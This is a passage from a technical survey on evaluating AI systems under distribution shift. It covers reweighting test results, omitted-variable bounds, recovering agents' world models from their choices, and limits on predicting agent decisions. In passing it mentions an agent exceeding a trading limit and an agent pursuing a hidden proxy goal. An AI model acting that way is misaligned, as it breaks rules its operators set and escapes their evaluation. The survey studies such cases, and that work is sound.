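Here $h(W,Z)$ is the share of cases with those values that goes into the subsample. In the example with types A and B, with nothing held fixed, the worst eighth of the data contains all 50 type B cases and 75 type A cases, a 60/40 mix with a failure rate of 8.6%, the same as in deployment. An evaluator who looked only at the worst half would have reported 2.9%.

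Holding some variables fixed keeps the shift realistic. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital. They let laboratory test ordering change but held the patients' demographics and disease status fixed. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the data, and the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subsample. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison within a single health network, and the researchers used the second hospital's known ordering rate to choose the subsample's size.

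Thams and colleagues object that it is hard to choose a plausible subsample size. In their simulated example, doctors tested 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any subsample below 27% of the data, the worst case was a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead describe a shift by numbers $\delta$ that change the log-odds of particular events, and compute

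$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \lambda}\; E_\delta[\ell]$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest shift that the analyst considers plausible. If $\delta$ is 1 for all patients, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. A doctor or manager can judge whether such a change is realistic.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell men from women in artificial photographs, then varied how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick went together with sex and age. Accuracy was 91.2% before the shift. With $\lambda = 2$, the worst shifts they found reduced it to 87.4% on average, and with $\lambda = 8$ it fell by an average of 23 points. They found these shifts by approximating the loss with a quadratic function of $\delta$. Searching with reweighted estimates instead found milder shifts, with a true accuracy of 88.9%, but estimated the accuracy at 82.1%,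 because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low by chance.

Neither approach estimates how likely the worst shift is. As Thams and colleagues warn, both can also give false confidence if the real change involves a variable the analyst did not record or did not allow to vary.

### Variables that the text does not reveal

The risk of missing a variable is especially high with language. To reweight prompts, evaluators usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and compare how common each representation is in the two environments. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out that the representation loses some of what is in the text, and that the text may not reveal relevant facts such as who wrote it. If these omitted variables affect the loss and differ between the environments,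 the estimate stays wrong no matter how many cases the evaluator collects.

Lin and colleagues give a limit on the error. Let $L$ be the true average loss in deployment and $L_s$ the estimate that adjusts only for the representation. Then

$$|L_s - L| \;\le\; \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The evaluator can calculate $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and $\nu$, whose square is the average squared weight. In the example with types A and B, $\nu^2$ is 3.58, and dividing the 1,000 tests by it gives the effective sample size of 279. The other three depend on the omitted variables. $C_Y$ measures how much including them would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ measures how much it would change the weights, and $\rho$ measures how strongly these two effects are correlated.

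In the earlier variation on that example, deployment contained only the harder half of the type B cases, so the true failure rate was 14.6%, but an evaluator who sees only the types predicts 8.6%. The factors in the bound are $\sigma \approx 0.13$, $\nu \approx 1.89$, $C_Y \approx 0.25$, $C_D \approx 0.95$ and $\rho = 1$. Their product is 0.06, so the bound equals the 6-point error. But the evaluator would need to know about the two halves to calculate it.

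In practice, the evaluator has to assume a value for the product $\rho\, C_Y C_D$. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a variable the evaluator does have, measuring the effect of omitting it, and using the result as a guide. The right value varies widely. When Lin and colleagues trained models to do well under the bound, an assumed product of about 0.8 worked best for predicting the emotional tone of sentences, while about 0.06 worked best for detecting hate speech. In the example with types A and B, these values would put the upper limit at about 29% and 10%, respectively.

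The researchers also used the results of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to estimate its performance on MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of such problems. The estimate was too high even after they adjusted for differences visible in the text. The overestimate was larger for problems whose underlying logic had changed than for those with only superficial changes. Lin and colleagues expected the original problems, but not the altered ones, to have been in GPT-4.1's training data, a difference that cannot be detected from a problem's wording.

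Their bound reached the true performance only after they raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the bound matched it, which required the results on the new problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary adjustment can be optimistic, but not that the bound would have predicted the true score in advance.

The same experiment shows that a good overlap score can be misleading. With representations from older models such as BERT, the average squared weight between MATH and the harder altered problems was close to 1, which would normally mean the two sets are almost the same. The value was much larger with GPT-4.1's own representation. The older models' representations did not capture the difference, so weights based on them could not correct for it.

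### Predicting accuracy from other models

A purely empirical method needs no causal diagram. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared many image models in an original and a shifted environment and found that accuracy in one was strongly correlated with accuracy in the other. The pattern held for several kinds of image, including satellite and wildlife photographs, and across model designs and amounts of training. If models with 80% and 90% accuracy in the original environment have 65% and 80% in the shifted one, a straight line through these points predicts 72.5% for a model with 85% in the original.

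Somebody must already have tested other models in the new environment and scored them against correct answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes the need for correct answers by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow one with a similar slope, so an evaluator can estimate the accuracy line from unlabelled inputs. The evaluator still needs a sample of inputs from the new environment and several models to run on them.

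The correlation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a dataset of tissue samples from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse it, so that models with higher accuracy in the old environment do worse in the new one. Shortcut features can also reverse it. On Colored MNIST, the colour-based system beat the shape-based one in the training environments but did far worse in the third. A line fitted to models that all use shape would badly overestimate the accuracy of a colour-based model there.

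The line is most useful for comparing a new model with similar ones when the evaluator has data from the new environment. It helps little if the new model works differently from the others. The evidence concerns average accuracy, so it may not extend to rare harmful behaviour.

### What a report must state

An outside reader can check a transported result only if the evaluation report describes both the tests and the intended use. A report that gives only the overall failure rate of 1.95% from the example does not let anyone work out the 8.6% for deployment. It needs to include:

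- the kinds of case tested, with the number of tests and failures for each, so that others can reweight the results
- the expected share of each kind in deployment, and the source of that estimate
- the kinds of case that will occur in deployment but did not appear in the tests
- the mechanisms that the evaluator assumes are the same in both environments, and those that may differ
- the largest shift under which the conclusion still holds, and the variables that the analysis allowed to change

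*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* adds the time period and the workflow in which people will use the system. Its example is a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Even if the program detects the disease well, using it in a clinic to decide on referrals or treatment requires further evidence from that setting.

Existing rules and guidance cover parts of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary playbook recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions for which it was validated. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act addresses assumptions about what the data measure and represent. The paper goes further and proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution states its claim, the evidence, the limits and what will happen if the justification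 fails. In the example with types A and B, the operator could agree to narrow the system's use or supply new evidence once the share of type B passes the 21% limit calculated earlier.

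## Recovering an agent's world model from its choices

The transport formulas require an evaluator to know which mechanisms differ between two environments. An agent that performs well in many altered environments needs similar knowledge, because the best action often depends on what causes what. Its choices may therefore reveal its *world model*. This is the account of how its surroundings work that its choices imply, whether or not the agent stores it anywhere. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent's choices do reveal its world model under certain conditions.

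The conditions concern *regret*, how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible policy in the same environment. If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every intervention in a large set, its policies under those interventions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its score. The model consists of a graph of causes and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The errors in these probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the model is exact when regret is zero. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

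The interventions in the set are *local*, meaning each changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object two steps to the left. The set also includes hiding some of the agent's observations and picking one of several interventions at random (a mixture).

### Finding where the preferred action flips

The proof depends on mixing interventions until the agent switches its choice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with a choice between two treatments, to which we can add numbers. In a simulated clinic, an antibiotic cures only bacterial infections and an antiviral cures only viral ones. The agent cannot see which infection a patient has, and its score is the share of patients cured. The evaluator wants to find the share $p$ of infections that are bacterial, as implied by the agent's choices.

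With probability $\alpha$, the evaluator makes the next patient's infection bacterial, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The agent knows $\alpha$. The share of bacterial infections is now

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

An agent with no regret prescribes the antiviral while $q$ is below one half and the antibiotic once it is above. If the agent switches at $\alpha = 0.375$, then $0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5$, so $p = 0.2$. (If the agent preferred the antibiotic from the start, the evaluator would make some infections viral instead.)

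To find causes, the evaluator repeats the procedure with another variable held fixed, for example with all patients vaccinated and then with none. If the implied share of bacterial infections changes, then in the agent's world model vaccination affects the type of infection. Holding the remaining variables fixed as well shows whether the effect is direct.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. The two cure rates are $q$ and $1-q$, so an agent with regret of up to 0.05 may choose the worse drug whenever the rates differ by no more than 0.05. A switch at $\alpha = 0.375$ shows only that $q$ lies between 0.475 and 0.525, so $p$ lies between 0.16 and 0.24. Doubling the permitted regret doubles the width of this range. If vaccination changed the share of bacterial infections by only a few percentage points, the evaluator could miss the effect.

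Choices cannot reveal a variable that never affects which action is best. If one drug cured everybody, the agent would always prescribe it, so its choices would carry no information about infections. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks. They also exclude rare coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Even a large dataset of features and labels is usually equally consistent with the features causing the labels and the labels causing the features. A classifier with low regret under every local change to the features or labels could be used to determine which causes which. No training method can therefore guarantee such a classifier from this dataset unless the developer adds assumptions or data from other environments.

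### How the assumptions compare with real evaluations

The evaluator must know the agent's utility function, meaning how it values each outcome. In the clinic, suppose the agent values a cure by the antiviral at two thirds of a cure by the antibiotic. It then switches at $q = 0.4$ instead of 0.5, and the same switch at $\alpha = 0.375$ implies that $p$ is 0.04 instead of 0.2. Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goal from its world model, because many combinations of the two produce the same choices. Evaluators of language-model agents know the instructions they gave, but not how the agent weighs them. An agent that exceeds a trading limit might give the rule little weight, or it might assign a low probability to enforcement.

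The theorem also assumes the agent knows about each shift. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward knowing that its patients have already received some treatment. They point out that the theorem also covers agents that do well without this information, since such agents could ignore it if they had it. But an agent that does well when informed may do badly when it has to notice the change itself. An evaluator can use the prompt to tell a language model about a shift, but users rarely tell it that they differ from the people in the test.

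The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. This holds for a classifier, since labelling a scan does not change the patient's disease, but not for an agent that edits files or trades over many periods. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such agents, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof, but they did not prove this.

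Finally, the proof uses the agent's exact policy under every mixture of interventions, which amounts to unlimited queries without noise. The clinic has one unknown probability, but a variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024, one for each combination of their values. Richens and Everitt's test used simulated environments with two hidden variables each.

Low regret under every local intervention is probably the hardest condition to meet. Agent A in the grass-and-sand maze failed it when somebody moved the pill. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to still reveal part of the causal model. Bellot and colleagues' bounds apply when an evaluator has observed only a few environments.

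### Agents that pursue goals over several steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction on decisions by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $p$. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

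The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, for every goal of depth up to $n$. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each transition probability $p$, with

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the goal depth. For a sticking door that opens on 34% of pushes, an agent that always does as well as possible has a bound of 0.16 at depth 19 and 0.07 at depth 100. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reaches 0.07 at a depth of about 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate world model if it maintains this rate on very long goals.

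The method estimates the probabilities of rare events poorly. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the error bound at depth 100 is 1.4 percentage points even for a perfect agent, so the agent's choices could fit a world in which the outcome never happens. An evaluator worried about rare harm would learn little from such an estimate. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal whatever the transition probability, so no procedure could recover the probability from it.

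In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the depth at which the agents' average shortfall stayed small. This suggests the method tolerates occasional failures, at least in a very small environment.

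A model recovered from an agent's goals contains less causal information than one recovered from its responses to interventions. Suppose a light and a lock always change together. The agent can plan well using the same policy whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light, so the model recovered from its goals would not show what happens when somebody disconnects the light.

### Random policies and hidden states

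The 2025 theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent that chooses at random has no sharp switching point, so the evaluator looks for where one action becomes more probable than the other. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always flips a coin between two options achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet the evaluator learns nothing from its choices. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but with larger constants.

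Cifuentes acknowledges that in the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to observe that it has. Only the agent's first choice depends on the transition probability. After that, wandering at random is optimal because there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could act optimally without tracking the hidden states, and Cifuentes leaves open what an evaluator could recover in that case.

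Cifuentes also simplified the goals, so that the agent need only choose between two alternatives at a time, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. With these goals, the error for deterministic agents shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to requiring one failure rate for all goals. They prove that an imperfect agent that always acts the same way in the same state must exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on a task achieves at most $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the best possible rate on the goal of completing that task 100 times in a row. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition.

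For the sticking door, the agent has to push the door $n$ times, returning to it after each attempt. The evaluator offers it two bets and lets its first action decide between them. If it starts with action $a$, the door must open exactly $r$ times. If it starts with action $b$, the door must open exactly $r+1$ times. Writing $p$ for the probability that a push opens the door, the first bet is at least as good when

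$$\binom{n}{r}p^r(1-p)^{n-r} \ge \binom{n}{r+1}p^{r+1}(1-p)^{n-r-1}, \quad \text{that is, when } p \le \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The evaluator offers the bets for $r = 0, 1, 2$ and so on up to $n-1$, and records the first $r$ at which the agent chooses $a$. With nine pushes, a true probability of 0.34 and an agent that makes no errors, the first five choices are:

| $r$ | Chance of exactly $r$ openings (action $a$) | Chance of exactly $r+1$ openings (action $b$) | Agent's choice |
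|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 11.0% | $b$ |
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.7% | $b$ |
| 2 | 22.7% | 27.3% | $b$ |
| 3 | 27.3% | 21.1% | $a$ |
| 4 | 21.1% | 10.9% | $a$ |

The choice of $b$ at $r = 2$ implies that $p$ is at least 0.3, and the choice of $a$ at $r = 3$ implies that it is at most 0.4. The estimate is the midpoint, $(3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.35$. Its error can be at most 0.05, and here it is 0.01. Each push involves two sub-goals, reaching the door to push it and obtaining the required result, so the goal has a depth of 19, counting the first action. The 2025 bound at that depth is about three times the maximum error of 0.05.

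For a failure rate $\delta$ below one half, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left[\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\,p\,(1-p)\right]$$

Adding pushes shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the bound never falls below about 0.03. At the same $\delta$, the switch at $r = 3$ places the door's probability between 0.28 and 0.43.

### Why certification needs the true value

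An agent that acts as if the door opened on 65% of pushes chooses $b$ up to $r = 5$ and $a$ from $r = 6$, which gives an estimate of 0.65. Its choices are as orderly as the accurate agent's, and they are bad only because the door really opens on 34% of pushes. At $r = 5$, for example, it bets on six openings (a 3.7% chance) instead of five (10.9%). An evaluator who did not know the true probability could not tell which agent was accurate.

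Lu and colleagues therefore certify a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The evaluator must get the true value from a simulator, logs or direct measurement. Measuring the door's probability to within 0.05 would take about 350 pushes. The procedure therefore checks the agent against a part of the world that the evaluator already understands. It examines only the agent's first actions, so it does not show that the agent then carries out its plan well.

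In tests on a small grid with 100 trials, only 7.3% of transitions were certified at a failure rate of 0.01, and 29.2% at 0.1. Estimates for certified transitions were much more accurate than for the rest, partly because certification removes transitions whose true value lies outside the implied range. A test in a 625-cell maze gave more independent evidence. With a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took a nearly optimal route, but with a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with an explicit model built from random exploration, so the result may not apply to a language model.

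Outside the certified transitions, the agent's behaviour guarantees much less. Suppose that an agent falls short of the best possible success rate by more than a fraction $\gamma$ on a set of goals. Lu and colleagues show that somebody could still describe a different world in which the same policy has a failure rate of only $\delta$, where $\delta$ is smaller than $\gamma$. In their construction, this invented world differs from the real one in at least one transition probability by more than

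$$\frac{(\gamma-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\text{success})}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, a best possible success rate of 80% and a depth of 10, the difference is at least 1.7 percentage points and could be much larger. An evaluator who assumes that the agent is competent and works backwards from its choices may therefore recover the invented world. The agent itself may still have an accurate world model and plan badly.

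### Tracking the world and being predictable

These theorems support the conclusion that an agent tracks the true dynamics where it performs well. Because they assume good performance, they do not show that an evaluator can predict the agent where its performance is unknown. If the clinic's evaluator does not know the agent's regret in a new ward, the theorem does not apply there. An evaluator who knows that the regret is almost zero, and knows how common bacterial infections are in that ward, can predict the agent's prescriptions without recovering a world model.

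A recovered model could still help with prediction if the agent acts on it. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not it succeeds in the real environment. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes. For the agent that acts as if the door opened on 65% of pushes, the evaluator would predict that it prefers one push at the door to a detour that works half the time, although the detour is better. But this prediction assumes that the agent has the same goal in the new situation and still acts consistently with its model, and the original tests don't establish either. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that a policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

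The theorems are more useful for finding failures. If an agent had low regret under every local intervention, the recovered causal model would be accurate. A clearly inaccurate model therefore means that the agent does badly under at least one local intervention, and the inaccurate part suggests which interventions to test. An evaluator who finds that the clinic agent's choices imply the wrong effect of vaccination should test the agent on a ward where the vaccination rate has changed.

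### Finite and noisy queries

In practice, an evaluator sees a limited number of sampled choices, not the complete policy. If the agent is deterministic and has a single switching point, the evaluator can locate the switch to within 0.001 in ten queries by halving the range of $\alpha$ each time. An agent that randomizes its choices takes many more queries. If it prescribes the antibiotic 55% of the time at some mixture, the evaluator needs nearly 400 repeats to establish that it prefers the antibiotic there, and must then do the same at other mixtures. Repeats reduce the sampling error but not the range that comes from the agent's regret.

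The general version of this problem is to determine how many sampled choices are enough to recover the causal graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. Levine listed it as open in September 2026 and suggested starting with two-variable diagrams, where researchers can compute every causal model that fits the observed choices and measure how much sampling noise degrades the estimate.

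## Limits on predicting choices from limited behaviour

To recover an agent's whole world model, an evaluator has to watch it under many interventions, but often they have seen it in only one or a few environments. Its choices elsewhere may still be partly predictable, because an agent that understands its surroundings and pursues a known score will avoid some actions. Bellot and colleagues worked out which actions an evaluator can rule out on this basis. For changes that fix a variable at a chosen value, they also proved that an evaluator cannot rule out any more actions from the same data and assumptions.

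### What the evaluator assumes

The agent picks the decision $d$ with the highest expected score $Y$, a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator can observe. It calculates this expectation from its world model $\widehat{M}$, a structural causal model that the evaluator cannot see.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its world model is right about the effects of every decision there:

$$\widehat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every } d$$

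Here $V$ stands for all the variables, $P_d$ for their real distribution when the decision is $d$, and $\widehat{P}_d$ for their distribution in the agent's model. Grounding is an assumption, most plausible for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. Two grounded agents can still disagree about what would happen if something other than the decision changed.

The *preference gap* is the difference between the expected scores of two decisions in the new environment, according to the agent's model:

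$$\Delta_{d > d^*} = E_{\widehat{M}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d), c] - E_{\widehat{M}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), c]$$

The shift is $\sigma$, and $c$ is what the agent observes before it decides. If the gap is positive, the agent prefers decision $d$ to $d^*$. The evaluator does not know the gap, but can look for its lowest value across all world models that fit the data. If even that value is positive, the agent will not choose $d^*$.

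An agent is *weakly predictable* if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decisions ruled out include every dangerous one. When there are only two decisions, the two notions are the same.

### Two world models that fit the same records

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical medical agent that chooses between two treatments. A patient who recovers has $Y = 1$, and blood pressure $Z$ is either 0 or 1. There are five hidden types of patient, all equally common:

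| Hidden type | Blood pressure $Z$ | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded agent that cannot see blood pressure prescribes treatment 1.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1. The records seem to make the prediction easy, since treatment 1 worked for everyone with $Z = 1$ and treatment 0 for only half of them. But those patients may differ from the others in hidden ways that also affect recovery. Two world models that agree on every entry in the table can disagree about the new environment:

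| Environment | World model | Value of treatment 0 | Value of treatment 1 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 | Treatment 1 |
| $Z$ fixed at 1 | First | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| $Z$ fixed at 1 | Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

The two models disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, who never had $Z = 1$ in the records. In the first model, once the drug fixes their blood pressure, treatment 1 works for types 3 and 5, and treatment 0 works for none of the three. In the second, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 works for none.

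The limits on the preference gap follow from the same division. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who had $Z = 1$ already, so every compatible model gives the same results for them. The records do not constrain the results for the other 60%. The value of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4, if it fails for all of the 60%, and at most 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are

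$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8$$

Both are negative, so each treatment is better under at least one compatible model, and the evaluator cannot rule out either. The second world model is the worst case for treatment 1, with a gap of exactly $-0.4$.

### Why common conditions are easier to predict

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation to any intervention $do(z)$. Among the recorded cases with decision $d$, let $a_d$ be the share in which both $z$ and $c$ held, $r_d$ the average score in those cases, and $b_d$ the share in which $z$ did not hold. The evaluator can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

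$$L(d) - U(d^*) > 0, \quad \text{where} \quad L(d) = \frac{a_d\,r_d}{a_d+b_d}, \quad U(d) = \frac{a_d\,r_d+b_d}{a_d+b_d}$$

$L(d)$ is the value of $d$ if it fails in every case where the records do not show what happens under $z$. $U(d^*)$ is the value of $d^*$ if it succeeds in all those cases. The evaluator can rule out $d^*$ only if $L(d) > U(d^*)$.

The condition is simpler if the agent observes nothing before it decides and its decision does not affect $z$. Let $p$ be the share of recorded cases in which $z$ held anyway, and $g$ the amount by which $d$ outscored $d^*$ in those cases. Then the condition is

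$$p\,g > 1 - p$$

The left side is the advantage of $d$ in the recorded cases, and the right side is the share of cases that could reverse it. In the medical example, $g$ is 0.5, so $p$ would have to be above two thirds, but it is 0.4. If 70% of patients had had $Z = 1$, with the same success rates, the gap would have been at least $0.35 - 0.30 = 0.05$, and the evaluator could have ruled out treatment 0. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, the evaluator can never rule anything out using a condition that held in half of the recorded cases or fewer.

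It is harder to predict the agent's choice in a specific situation $c$. Suppose $z$ held in 90% of the records, but $z$ and $c$ occurred together in only 8%. In the worst model compatible with the records, the intervention puts the 10% of cases where $z$ did not hold into situation $c$, where they outnumber the 8% recorded there. Even if one treatment had always failed in the recorded cases and the other had always worked, the evaluator could not rule out the agent choosing the one that failed.

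The theorem assumes unlimited data. With $p$ at 70%, the evaluator would need records of about 670 patients on each treatment for a 95% interval around the estimate of 0.05 to exclude zero.

The formula's terms describe how the environment responds to each decision, not which decisions the agent makes. To predict the agent's choices, the evaluator assumes that the agent knows these responses and acts on them. The evaluator therefore needs records of every decision, including those the agent avoids. An agent that always prescribes treatment 1, for example, provides no data on treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues suggest that records from a period of exploration could fill this gap.

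### Seeing, doing and imagining

More records of the same kind would not settle which treatment the agent prefers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions into three levels, about what we see, what happens when we act, and what would have happened if things had been different. Its causal hierarchy theorem implies that answers at one level generally do not determine answers at a higher one. The medical records come from experiments on the treatment, but blood pressure varied by itself, so the records do not determine what would happen if somebody set it to a chosen value.

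Some questions about fairness and harm belong to the third level, such as whether, according to the agent's world model, a person would have received a different score as a member of another group. If the average score in the person's own group is 0.7, Bellot and colleagues show that the implied difference can be anything from $-0.7$ to $+0.3$. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an evaluator cannot use the records to prove that the agent's model implies unfair treatment or to show that it comes close to implying fair treatment. This limit concerns the agent's beliefs, and a name-swap test can still show whether the agent treats two applicants differently.

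The records say more about harm, which Bellot and colleagues define as the share $\Omega$ of people who would have done well under a default decision $d_0$ but do badly under $d$. The bounds printed in the paper, however, are for the share who would do well under both. From the paper's own definition, with a score of 0 or 1, the correct bounds are

$$\max\{0,\; E_{P_{d_0}}[Y] - E_{P_d}[Y]\} \;\le\; \Omega \;\le\; \min\{E_{P_{d_0}}[Y],\; 1 - E_{P_d}[Y]\}$$

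If both decisions succeed 90% of the time, at most 10% of people are harmed. The printed formula gives 80% to 90%.

### Further environments and vaguer shifts

Records from a second environment can help if the agent is grounded there too. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and salt intake, and that 40% of the patients in the original records had both at the required level. As before, treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. In a trial that fixed only salt intake, 80% of patients had the required blood pressure, and the treatments had the same success rates among them. The trial reduces the share of cases without evidence from 60% to 20%. Treatment 1 now has a value of at least 0.8 and treatment 0 a value of at most $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so the evaluator can rule out treatment 0.

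In the second theorem, the evaluator calculates $L$ and $U$ separately for each environment and uses the best combination:

$$\max_{i,j}\,\big[L_i(d) - U_j(d^*)\big] > 0$$

The lower limit for one decision can come from environment $i$ and the upper limit for the other from environment $j$. Each environment must have fixed either no variables or only variables that the new environment also fixes. Adding an environment never loosens the bound. The published proof that the bound cannot be improved covers two environments.

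The third theorem covers the case where the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how. The preference gap can then be anything from $-1$ to 1, whatever the records show. For example, the agent's world model might imply that everyone who recovered on treatment 1 needed the blood pressure they had, and that everyone who did not recover on treatment 0 would have recovered with the opposite blood pressure. If the agent expects the shift to reverse everyone's blood pressure, it expects treatment 1 to work for nobody and treatment 0 to work for everybody. Another model that fits the same records implies the reverse.

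Data on the new environment's inputs can restore some predictability, according to the fourth theorem. The evaluator and the agent need to know only how common each kind of input is, and not how well the treatments work there. Let $q$ be the share of new patients with $Z = 1$. If the agent sees only blood pressure and meets such a patient, the evaluator can rule out the worse treatment when

$$q + p\,(1+g) > 2$$

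Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the medical agent from young patients to older ones, 90% of whom have $Z = 1$. The left side is then $0.9 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.5$, which is too low to rule out treatment 0. The lowest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is about $-0.56$ (the paper gives $-0.55$), compared with $-1$ when nothing is known about the shift. Ruling out treatment 0 would have required at least 74% of the original patients to have $Z = 1$, so the condition must be common in both environments.

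This last bound can sometimes be tightened. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, the paper's formula gives a lower bound of $-1$ on the gap, but it allows treatment 1 a success rate above 100%. Capping that rate at 100% raises the bound to $-0.89$.

### Imperfect agents and known structure

Real agents do not have perfect beliefs, and their goals may differ from the score the evaluator observes. The table shows how much each relaxation loosens the bounds in the medical example.

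| Assumptions | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$ fixed at 1, exact beliefs, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but beliefs are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same, but with a hidden proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Unspecified shift in $Z$ | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues measured the error in imperfect beliefs by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They estimated the bounds by sampling distributions within 0.1 of the real one, but sampling can miss the worst case. Moving 10 percentage points of probability in the least favourable direction gives $-0.6$ and $-0.9$.

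An agent may also fail to notice small differences in value. If it reliably avoids a decision only when an alternative is better by more than $\lambda$, the evaluator must replace the zero in the theorems with $\lambda$. The gap of 0.05 calculated for 70% of patients would be too small to predict the choice of an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$.

A hidden proxy goal is a greater problem. Suppose the agent maximises its own measure of health, $Y^*$, instead of the recorded one. If nothing connects the two measures, the preference gap is unconstrained. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the recorded measure indicates health, the agent's does too at least 90% of the time. This gives the bounds of $-0.64$ and $-0.82$, but it still allows the agent to count any number of sick patients as healthy, so the lowest possible gap can never be above zero and no data could rule out a treatment. If the agent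 counts at most 10% of sick patients as healthy, the bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 rises from $-0.64$ to $-0.46$, and with more favourable records the evaluator could rule out a treatment.

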